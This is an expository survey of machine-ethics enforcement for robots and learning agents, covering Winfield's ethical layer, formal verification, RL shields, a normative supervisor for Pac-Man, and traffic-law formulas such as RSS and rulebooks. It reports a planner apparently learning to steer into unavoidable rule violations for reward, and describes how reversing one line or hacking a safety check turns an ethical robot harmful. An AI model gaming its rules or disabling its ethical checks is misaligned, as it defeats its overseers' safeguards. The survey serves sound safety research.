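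They also argue that a robot needs to consider only a few options, citing a study of human reasoning in which the best-fitting model had people weighing no more than two or three strategies at a time. Considering fewer options is faster, but it makes the generation module more important, since the layer cannot choose a good option that the module has not generated.

### Asimov's laws on two humanoids

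Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One had the layer and the other played a human. The experimenters marked two places, A and B, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena and declared one of them dangerous. About once a second, the layer evaluated sending its robot to A, to B and, if the "human" was walking, to each of three points on the human's predicted path. The experimenters set the "human" to walk at about 3 centimetres a second and the other robot at about 8, to give that robot more opportunity to intercept.

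The rules were Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. For each option, the simulator predicted how far from the danger the human and the robot would end up. The evaluation module converted each distance *d*, in metres, into a safety score between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Someone standing at the dangerous place scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. In the 2016 version, the human counts as safe if they score above 0.75, which means ending up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. If the human is safe and has given no order, the module adds the robot's score to the human's. Otherwise, it counts only the human's score. It changes the robot's destination only if the best option scores more than 0.2 above the worst.

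| Test | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot is heading for the dangerous place, and the human stands still | The robot goes to the safe place |
| Obedience | As above, but the human has ordered the robot to go there | The robot goes to the dangerous place |
| Human safety | The human walks towards danger at A, and the robot is heading for B | The robot intercepts the human, then goes to B |
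| Safety against an order | As above, but the human has ordered the robot to go to B | The robot leaves its ordered route to intercept the human, then goes to B |

Once the robot has an order, the layer scores each option only on the human's safety. In the second test, the human stood still and was equally safe under every option, so all the options scored the same. The layer did not intervene, and the robot obeyed the order and kept the destination it was given. Under the same scoring, it would obey a pointless order to destroy itself.

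The next test used the same software with two humans, each walking towards a different dangerous place. The sensible course would be to stop the one closest to danger and then try to reach the other. When the experimenters varied the walking speeds, the robot instead headed for the slower human every time. The layer compares the results of single actions and does not evaluate one rescue followed by another. Stopping the slower walker scores higher because it leaves that person further from danger.

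Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this behaviour, and they accept that people could regard it as unethical. To find such behaviour, they propose formal verification, which uses mathematics to check software against a written requirement. But nothing had malfunctioned and the robot was following its scoring rule correctly, so verification would reveal the problem only if somebody had already written a requirement to put the most urgent case first.

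Critics have also objected that robots like these are merely "safety plus" machines. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply in *Machine Ethics*, their review of the field, that a person who stops a child from walking into a hole performs a moral act, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. A moral philosopher they quote grants only that the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". This weaker description fits the experiments better, since the robot measures harm only by distance from danger.

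The method can be extended to other kinds of harm, but the simulator may then contribute little. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. It should keep reminding a patient who refuses if the benefit of the medicine, or the harm of missing it, is large enough. They suggest that a health worker or a database could supply those figures, so the important prediction would come from outside the robot.

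### The dark side

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of code. They based the experiment on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor served as response buttons, one right and one wrong. Of the two NAO robots, one played the human and the other played the assistant, and only the assistant knew which button was right. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either, and its simulator assumed that the human would follow its pointing.

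The assistant robot used the same safety formula as before, with the wrong button treated as the danger. The 2016 draft of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the three versions of the line of code that sets which score to maximise.

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
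| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, blocking the human if they were heading there too |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign in front | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". They argue that helping and harming people require the same knowledge, so a robot that understands people's goals and weaknesses well enough to protect them is also well equipped to exploit them.

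The argument applies more strongly to enforcers than to validators that can only veto. If somebody reverses the rules of a veto-only module, it will block good actions and allow bad ones, but only if the planner proposes them. The Ethical Layer generates its own options and forces the robot to carry them out, so reversing its rules would make it search for harmful actions.

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss several ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. They see no technical defence against that, though fear of exposure should discourage it. Standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, might also help. A user or support engineer could also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. To prevent this, Vanderelst and Winfield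 would fix the rules in the robot so that neither could adjust them.

They consider hacking the most serious risk, because an attacker might change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encrypting the rules would help, as would making each robot confirm them with a secure server. A robot that fails this check shuts down in the 2016 draft, but in the 2018 version it keeps operating without its ethical rules. The later design avoids stranding the robot, but an attacker who could make the check fail could turn off its ethical rules.

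Their conclusion also changed between the two versions. The draft advocates ethical robots, provided that laws govern their use. The published paper expresses "serious doubts over the wisdom" of building explicit ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Both versions report the same experiments, so the harsher conclusion rests on the added argument that a few rules in one place make an easy target for hackers. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

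Making the rules permanent also has a drawback. If a hospital finds in simulation that a rule causes needless vetoes, someone has to be able to change it. Arkin's "two-key" permission is a compromise that allows changes but limits who can make them.

### Checking every predicted outcome

Meanwhile, computer scientists had begun to test whether the engine always followed its own rules. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a model checker, a program that tests whether a given statement holds in every state another program can reach. They rewrote the consequence engine in a simple language that the checker could handle and at first placed it in a small artificial world.

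This world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell in. It also calculated that one human never fell in, while the other had a 71.9% probability of falling in. These figures differ greatly from the results with the wheeled robots. In the grid, the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. Although the calculation was exact, the grid was too crude to predict what real robots would do.

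Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without its environment. They gave it four unnamed actions and had the checker assign each action any combination of four outcomes, in which either the human or the robot ended up in the hole or in a collision. Across all 65,536 resulting combinations, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it had predicted the same for every other action.

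### Rules written as beliefs

Dennis and colleagues verified a rewritten version of the engine. The robots themselves chose actions by adding up numerical scores, which are hard for people to interpret and give a model checker an enormous number of cases to explore. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced the combined score with logical rules in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). This partly reversed the approach of the 2017 paper, which had offered simulation as an alternative to the logic used in most earlier ethical robots.

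The rules follow a programming style called beliefs, desires and intentions. The program keeps a list of beliefs, such as "task 1 is available" or "the human is close to danger", and each rule applies when the list meets its conditions. The style also allows goals, but this module did not need any. The module compares the available tasks in pairs and prefers the one that keeps the human further from danger. If both keep the human far enough away, it prefers the one that better carries out the human's order, and after that the one that is safer for the robot.

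Two rules break the remaining ties. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers a task that gets it to the meeting point with time to spare, in case the simulated walking times are wrong. If the human is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a NAO may fall on the way.

Setting the distance that counts as "far enough" is an ethical choice. In most of the tests, this distance was 1.5 metres for both the human and the robot. Raising the robot's threshold would make it protect itself more without changing the wording of the laws.

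The new version also has a module for finding alternatives, called the Planner Module, which is separate from the robot's ordinary planner. It runs only if every available task would leave the human too close to danger. It then proposes three points on the human's predicted path, the earliest one that the robot can reach in time and two further along, and the simulator tests these as well. This implements the earlier idea of a loop, although Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this way of choosing points would not carry over to other situations.

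They repeated the four NAO tests and reported one representative run of each. In the rescue, the simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong, so the robot approached the human from the side instead of head-on, but it still stopped them. In a further test with the extra rules, the robot chose a later meeting point and reached the path before the human did. This interception worked better, but the human got closer to the danger before the robot stopped them. The team had also cut the danger thresholds to 1 metre so that the extra rules would work in the small arena, so the improvement may not be due to the rules alone.

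### The ethical black box

Bremner and colleagues also gave the robot an ethical black box, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed in 2017. Modelled on aircraft flight recorders, it keeps a timestamped log of the robots' positions, the tasks considered, the predicted distances for each task, the module's beliefs, the rules that applied and the result of each comparison. In the rescue, for example, the log shows that the robot rejected the third meeting point because it would have let the human get too close to the danger.

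A black box is useful only if the right people can read it. Some cars already record similar data, but Bremner and colleagues complain that manufacturers let only their own experts see it. The *Machine Ethics* review recommends a probationary period for any robot that reasons about ethics, during which a panel would examine every ethical decision it made, including those that caused no harm. At the time of the review, there had been only five experimental demonstrations of such robots, all in laboratories.

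The log records the robot's beliefs, which may be false. If the perception software misses a person in a corridor, the log will show a careful decision based on the corridor being empty, and investigators will need other evidence to find out what went wrong.

### What the proof covers

For the NAO robot, the model checker supplied every possible combination of beliefs and comparison results and checked which task the module selected. One of the properties it proved corresponds to Asimov's third law:

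> If the robot chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself than another, the other task would put the human in more danger or carry out the human's order less well.

With two tasks to choose from, the checker explored 1,192 states in less than a minute. With three, it was still running after a week, and the team stopped it. Part of the problem was that it was checking combinations that real distances can't produce, in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. After the team excluded these combinations, the checker explored 1.7 million states and proved each law in about three days.

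The circles had also made another property fail, that the robot always eventually chooses a task. If every task is worse than some other task, none is best, and the module selects nothing. With the circles excluded, the checker proved this property too. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a monitor on the working robot could check such assumptions and react if one is false.

The check covered three tasks, on the grounds that the Planner Module adds three. But in the rescue tests the robot compared five, counting the two marked places. The result probably holds for five tasks too, because the module compares them in pairs, but the checker did not show this.

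The proof also does not cover most of the robot. Bremner and colleagues say they cannot show that it always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the cameras lose track of the human, the module has no belief that anybody is in danger, and it can satisfy every property while the human walks into the hazard. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop, the module will reason correctly from that prediction and choose the wrong task. The checker also examined a model that the team's software extracted from the robot's program, not the running program.

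The properties restate Asimov's laws, so the proof shows only that the module follows those laws, not that the laws are good. The same method could prove that the aggressive robot in the shell game always chooses the option that hurts the player most.

### A house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that it is not enough to check whether rules are good by the common method of showing them to the people they affect and asking for approval. Their main example is a mistake in a system that Dennis had helped to build.

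The system controlled a smart home and followed the principle of double effect. This doctrine from Catholic theology allows an action with both good and bad consequences only if the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad, and the bad is not the means of achieving the good. In the developers' example, there is a fire at night, and the house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

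The house would not evacuate anyone. People needed to see to leave, and they needed the lights on to see. Because the lights had a negative value, the system counted them as a bad means to a good end, which the principle forbids however small the harm and however large the benefit. Each line of the description looked reasonable, and the developers had missed the problem. They could not agree on a solution at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate side effect of the lights, so that it is no longer a means to safety.

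Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers need to prove two kinds of property. The first is that the software applies its ethical theory correctly. The proof about Asimov's laws was of this kind, and they say it did not show whether the laws matched the values of the people concerned. The second is that the system gives the right answer in a particular scenario where people already agree on what that answer is. The smart home would have passed the first kind of check, since it applied the principle exactly as written.

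A scenario property for the two-human experiment might require the robot to first stop the person who will reach danger soonest, which would have exposed the preference for slow walkers. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the system always evacuates when there is a fire, regardless of the time of day or what else is happening. The time of day matters because the mistake would not have appeared in a daytime fire, when people can find their way out without the lights.

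## Enforcing rules on planners that learn, from 2017

Engineers wrote the planners of Arkin's and Winfield's robots by hand. A planner trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that lead to the most reward over time. The result, called a policy, is a set of numbers or a neural network that picks an action for each situation but contains no readable reasons for its choices.

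A developer can try to teach the planner a rule by penalizing it for breaking the rule. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, object that penalties often give only limited guarantees, cope badly with exceptions and conflicting rules, and require retraining whenever a rule changes. Ranking the rules strictly can also backfire. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, imagine a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions above everything else and therefore stays in the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

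They tested penalties on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze with two wandering ghosts. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but for a short time after eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. One rule in the tests was not to eat them. Without penalties, the trained players ate about 3.7 ghosts a game. With penalties, they ate about one every 110 or 210 games (0.0089 or 0.0048 a game), depending on the learning method. If the rule must never be broken, something else has to stop the remaining cases.

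### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a separate module, the shield, that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. The learning method stays largely unchanged. An engineer supplies a coarse model of the environment and a rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The model lists what could happen after each action, but not how likely it is.

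A program turns the rule and the model of the environment into a game. On each turn the environment can do anything the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid ever breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could take the system out of this region.

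One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

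### A corridor that ends in stairs

The same calculation is short enough to do by hand for an invented delivery robot. The robot drives along a corridor that is divided into squares and ends at a staircase. At each step it can stop, go slowly (1 square) or go fast (2 squares), but it cannot switch directly between fast and stopped. If the floor is wet, a moving robot slides one extra square. The rule is that the robot must never reach the stairs.

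1. A robot that is stopped or moving slowly can choose to stop at the next step, so it is safe at any distance.
2. A fast robot has to cover at least one more square, or two if the floor is wet. If the stairs are one or two squares away, it may fall whatever it does. The program marks these two states as lost.
3. The program looks for other states in which every action could lead to a lost state or a fall. There are none. A fast robot three squares away, for example, can slow down, which leaves it at least one square from the stairs and able to stop.

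The winning region is therefore every state except the two lost ones. When the robot is moving slowly, the shield allows the following actions.

| Squares to the stairs | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Stop |
| 3 to 5 | Stop, go slowly |
| 6 or more | Stop, go slowly, go fast |

If the robot is five squares from the stairs, going fast would not make it fall at that step. A validator that checked only the next position would therefore approve the action, even though it could leave the robot two squares from the stairs at full speed, when no action is certain to prevent a fall.

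Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if something in the model could turn it into a violation. On a dry day, though, the corridor shield still needlessly stops the robot from going fast at four or five squares. Other shields, such as those in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), aim to guarantee a probability of safety instead of certainty.

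### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can either give the planner a list of allowed actions or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first kind preemptive and the second post-posed. Koenighofer and colleagues (2024) call them pre-shielding and post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The correcting version works even with a planner that has finished training, because the planner needs no information about the shield. However, the shield has to choose the replacement action without information about the planner's goals. In the basic design, it picks an arbitrary safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also let the planner submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

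If the shield corrects a planner during training, the developer has to decide whether to score the rejected action with a penalty or with the reward that the replacement earned. In a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, a robot found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalties for the rejected ones. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route.

Shielding did not slow learning in these tests, and often sped it up. When a simulated car learned to drive round a block, the unshielded version was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded version learned faster and never crashed. In the grid tests, learning was faster partly because each correction taught the robot about several actions at once. However, the shield in those tests had a precise model of the grid, so they don't show how a shield with a wrong model would perform.

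### A Pac-Man that does not eat ghosts

A rule such as "do not fall down the stairs" fits temporal logic well, but ethical rules often have exceptions and conflict with one another. For such rules, Neufeld and her colleagues built a module called the normative supervisor, introduced in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). It uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a conclusion, as an "unless" clause does.

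Before each move, the supervisor translates the state of the game into logical facts and runs a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from facts and rules. The supervisor then removes the forbidden moves, and the planner picks the best remaining move. The rule "do not eat ghosts" mentions none of Pac-Man's five actions (the four directions and stopping), so the team added linking rules. Under one of these, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is one step from the square to the north. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97.

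Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each set of rules, using a planner that had learned to eat ghosts for points.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Also keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the basic rule, Pac-Man lost the points for eating ghosts but won almost as often. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when he was trapped in a passage with an edible ghost on each side. The stricter rules prevented this by never letting the ghosts become edible, but he played far worse under them. In the last row, he was certain to lose because the forbidden areas contained food he needed. In the row above, he could win, but the planner had no information about the ban and kept recommending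 the blocked move. Its next choice was sometimes to stand still, and a ghost ate him while he waited.

Records of the games also exposed a gap in the rules. In a trial of 100 games where the rules protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate it once without breaking any rule. Both had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible before resolving the collision. The team added a rule against entering a power pellet's square when a ghost was nearby, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. A drop from one to none is too small to show that the rule worked. A better-trained player also ate none in 1,000 games without the rule, so the weaker player was more useful for finding the gap.

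The supervisor cut ghost-eating by about 97.5%, while the penalties in the 2026 experiments cut it by more than 99.7%. The mazes and learning methods differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are evidence against assuming that a separate module always prevents more violations than training. The supervisor checks one move at a time, whereas a learner can learn to stay out of narrow passages. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) combines the two approaches by using the supervisor during training to decide when to penalize the planner.

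### When every action breaks a rule

If no move is allowed, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes that each move in turn is obligatory, and counts the rules that then apply and the rules that this overrides:

score = rules applied − rules overridden

The validator passes the highest-scoring move to the planner, or several moves if they tie. The method is easy to check, but it counts rules without weighing the harm of breaking them. A ban on injuring people counts the same as a ban on blocking a corridor, and splitting one rule into two would double its influence.

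Some duties arise only when another duty has been broken. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In the standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. A hospital robot that has wrongly gone behind a curtain, for example, should leave at once and tell a nurse. Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man the rule that if he eats a ghost, he must stand still while doing it. They applied the rule to a recorded situation with one edible ghost directly to the east and another round a corner to the northwest. Moving east or west would now break two rules, while stopping would break only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

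An ordinary shield cannot make this choice because its rule only divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once a trace has broken the rule, nothing that follows can make it acceptable, so every continuation counts as equally bad. The 2026 system avoids this problem by using temporal logic only to describe violations and giving each violation its own penalty. When Neufeld and colleagues required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost, the trained players failed to do so at most 0.0032 times per game on average.

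### Reasons revised by criticism

The shields and the supervisor described above start from rules that somebody wrote beforehand. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a shield that starts with no rules and builds them up from criticism. Each rule links a fact to a kind of action, for example "someone is drowning, so rescue them", and some rules have priority over others.

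In their example, an agent carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water. The agent can also pull people out of the water. It has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. Then someone is drowning while another person on the bridge blocks the way to them. The agent has no ranking for the two rules, so it picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the shield blocks the step onto the bridge, and the agent stands still.

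A "moral judge", either a person or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning. The software adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules the agent followed on that occasion. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states that this guarantees the agent's reasoning will agree with the feedback in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts.

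The value of this guarantee depends on which facts the software records. If it records only that someone is on the bridge, one criticism determines how it ranks the rules, whether that is one adult or five children. The 2024 algorithm adds rankings but never removes any, so if two judges disagreed and gave opposite criticisms, it would rank each rule above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, and their paper is a formal proposal without experiments. The agent must also make a mistake before anyone can criticise it, which is a strong reason to train it in a simulator.

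*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) uses the same kind of feedback in a larger design. The critic, which can also be an expert committee, must state both the action the agent should have taken and the reason.

### Motion between decisions

The grid robots and Pac-Man move in separate steps, but a car keeps moving between commands. The cruise-control enforcer built by Sarwar and colleagues handles this with a hybrid automaton, a model that has modes, such as accelerating, cruising and braking, and equations for how the speed and the gap to the car in front change in each mode. The model also specifies when the car may stay in a mode or switch to another.

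The controller issues a command once a second, and the enforcer uses the equations to predict what will happen before the next one. In the test run, the gap shrinks to 100 metres after 5.22 seconds. The model does not allow acceleration below that distance, so the enforcer inserts a command to cruise at that moment. A validator that acted only on whole seconds would have inserted it 0.78 seconds late.

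To set the conditions for each mode, the team calculated the highest safe speed at each distance:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2K(d − 10))

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, K is the hardest braking available (6 metres per second squared), d is the gap in metres, and 10 is the minimum gap. At 30 metres behind a car doing 50 km/h, the limit is about 75 km/h.

The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is fast enough for this task. The method works only if every acceptable state offers some corrective action, and only for classes of model whose future states software can compute. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one simulated run in which the car in front never changed speed. If that car braked at 6 metres per second squared just after one observation, the gap would shrink 3 metres more than predicted before the next.

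### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee likewise holds only if the environment behaves in ways its model allows. Suppose the engineer who modelled the corridor forgot that the floor could be wet. In the model, a fast robot two squares from the stairs can slow down in time, so the shield lets the robot go fast from four squares away. On a wet floor, the robot slides three squares and ends up next to the stairs at full speed. It falls on its next move without the shield having blocked any action.

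If the environment does something the model rules out, the shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action from then on. The mismatch counts as a win for the system in the game, because the shield is required to work only in environments that fit the model, and after that no action can lose. An engineer could instead have the mismatch trigger a fallback.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, but argue that no system can tell which actions are unsafe without one. Their argument is convincing for stairs and water tanks, where an engineer can measure the worst case. The worst case for a patient's dignity is harder to define, and a model that allows for every possible reaction could block almost everything the robot might do.

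A planner trained behind a shield may also come to depend on it. Suppose the corridor robot keeps choosing "go fast" at five squares, and the shield replaces it with "go slowly" each time. If the planner gives the rejected action the reward that the replacement earned, it learns that "go fast" works as well as "go slowly". Penalising rejected actions discourages this, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe choices may remain in the policy either way, so the shield has to stay on after training. Their experiments compare agents trained with and without a shield, but do not measure how the shielded agents behave once the shield is removed.

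A planner that learns might also exploit the rules. In one Pac-Man test, Neufeld and colleagues lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had broken it. He broke it 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain ban. The researchers suspect that the planner learned from the extra points to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. But the 97 includes ghosts he was by then allowed to eat, and the difference between 55 and 43 violations is small enough to be chance. The researchers still suggest withholding rewards that follow from a violation.

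A planner trained without its validator can perform badly once the validator is added, like the Pac-Man that stood still and lost. Training the two together avoids this problem but makes it riskier to switch the validator off. If hospital staff disable a shield because of its needless vetoes, the robot may never have learned to slow down before the stairs on its own.

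## Traffic law as formulas tested in simulation, from 2017

Rule validators came to be tested mainly on driving, partly because engineers can measure the worst case for a car, much as they can for stairs or a water tank. Governments had also already written the rules down. Simulators can take a complete driving system through junctions, fog and heavy traffic. Many breaches can be measured in metres, seconds or kilometres per hour, so people can usually agree on whether a car ran a red light.

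Testing against the law also catches bad driving that harms nobody. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) point out in *LawBreaker* that earlier simulated tests mostly checked whether a car reached its destination without a collision. A car that jumped every red light could pass such a test if it happened not to hit anything.

### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. They begin by conceding that the most a car can guarantee is that it will not cause a crash. It cannot guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

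RSS turns five everyday driving rules into formulas:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving in front of them.
3. Do not insist on priority when others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without creating a new one.

For the first rule, the formula supposes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes to a stop. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

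d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
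| b_min | Braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the rear car expects of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, which is 15 + 1 = 16 metres. By then it may be doing 17 m/s, and the third term gives its braking distance from that speed, 36.1 metres. The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 16 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs only 15 metres. The cruise-control formula used by Sarwar and colleagues omits response time and assumes that both cars brake equally hard.

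When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than *a*, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel, and describes how to feed counterexamples from simulation back into the formal model.

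The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max. Setting b_max very high covers more cases but makes driving extremely defensive. An infinite value means treating every vehicle ahead as stationary, which raises the distance in the example to 52 metres. With 5 m/s², the distance falls below 30 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values define what drivers may assume about one another.

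*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as obliging vehicles to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. It adds that software cannot derive further consequences from RSS's rules because they are equations, not logical statements.

### Which rule to break

A car sometimes cannot obey every traffic rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. For example, a speed rule can multiply the time spent above the limit by the highest excess speed, and a rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Slowing down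 therefore reduces the measured violation even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. In this invented case, the rulebook has four rules, from most to least important:

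1. Do not collide with anyone.
2. Leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space.
3. Do not hold up traffic for more than 30 seconds.
4. Do not cross a solid line.

| Plan | Collision | Missing space | Delay beyond 30 s | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 60 s | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 s |

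The car crosses the line because that plan breaks only the least important rule. If a vehicle is coming the other way, crossing would break the first rule, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

If the developer swaps the last two rules, the car follows the cyclist for as long as the line stays solid, because no delay can outweigh even a brief crossing. In the original order, one second of delay beyond the 30 is enough to justify crossing. The choice of 30 seconds therefore affects the car's behaviour as much as the ranking does.

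A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In an example with an obstacle in the road, Censi and colleagues do not rank keeping in lane against keeping clear of the obstacle, so the rulebook does not determine whether the car passes close to it or crosses the lane boundary. Developers can add the missing priority later, for instance to suit a particular country.

In another of their examples, a more troubling one, a car cannot stop for an object in its lane, and an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. Because the ranking is strict, the same two rules would make a car accept a severe crash caused by somebody else to avoid a mild one that was its own fault. That may limit the manufacturer's liability, but it is hard to defend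 as a way of protecting people. Censi and colleagues say that countries would ideally set such priorities after public debate.

The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) lets the ranking of rule groups change with the context, such as when an emergency vehicle is nearby. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the use of ranked rules to risk. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranked rules with a formal language that many researchers now use for traffic law.

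### From a trace to a score

Signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities, such as speed, should behave over time. Like the logic behind shields, it has operators for time, but its conditions can contain numbers and its operators can have time limits. Given a trace, software can calculate a robustness score, which is positive if the car obeyed the formula and negative if it broke it. The size of the score shows by how much the car obeyed or broke the formula.

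| Operator | When the formula is true | Example | How to calculate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | The condition holds at every moment | The car stays below the speed limit | Take the lowest margin in the trace |
| Eventually | The condition holds at least once within the time limit | At a red light, the car stops within three time steps | Take the highest margin within the limit |
| Until | One condition holds until another becomes true | At a junction without lights, the car stays stopped until no vehicle with priority is ahead | For each possible end point, take the lowest margin up to then, and choose the highest of these |

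If fog lowers the speed limit to 30 km/h, the rule is "always, speed below 30", and the margin at each moment is 30 minus the speed.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 22 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 27 |
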